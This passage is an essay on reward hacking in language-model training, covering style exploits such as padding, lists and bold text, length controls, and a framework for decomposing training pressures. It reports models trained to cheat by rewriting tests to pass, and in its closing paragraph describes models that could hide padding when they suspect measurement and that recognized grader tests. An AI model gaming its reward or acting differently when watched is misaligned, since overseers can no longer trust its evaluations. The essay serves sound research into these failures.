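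Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, is an attempt to measure these pressures better. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested the framework across several training setups and models. They want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

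The linear model illustrates how such an accounting could help with style. In the invented example with bold, lists and confidence, lists had shifted by 1.3 standard deviations before the length control. The reward for lists themselves accounted for 0.5 of that shift, and the reward for length accounted for the other 0.8, because longer answers had more lists. A length control removes only the 0.8. A developer who knew both numbers would not mistake the remaining 0.5 for a new exploit.

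### Optimization or malfunction

The case for calling style exploits misaligned optimization is that training raised the score, as it was built to do, while the score stopped matching what people wanted. Calling them a malfunction wrongly implies that a part is broken. It also encourages the wrong repair, because a developer who thinks of padding as a glitch will patch it and move on. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on a list of known faults, the new policy exploited the retrained model as well.

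Some evidence also suggests that milder and more serious forms are connected. Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. However, rewriting a test so that it passes is very different from adding an unnecessary list, and the result doesn't show that training on a reward that favours lists would have the same effect.

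One argument against the term is that much of what it would cover is not clearly bad. Zhang and colleagues' policies used far more bold text after three rounds of DPO, but they also scored better at math. A model that improves while developing a stylistic habit has not hacked its reward under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The GRPO runs with the strongest length penalty do meet that definition if accuracy on open questions is the true reward, but they are evidence against a badly chosen correction at least as much as against the learned reward.

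The term "misaligned optimization" can also mislead people into thinking that the model is optimizing. In RLHF, the training algorithm does the optimizing, and the trained model may have only a disposition to write a certain way. For length and formatting, the term fairly describes the training process but not the model.

If a model pads from habit, counting words will reveal the padding, and further training on a better reward should reduce it. But a reward-seeking model could write briefly whenever it suspected that someone was measuring length, so a clean style audit would not show that it had stopped padding. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models recognized the choice between grader and user as a test and picked the user for that reason.
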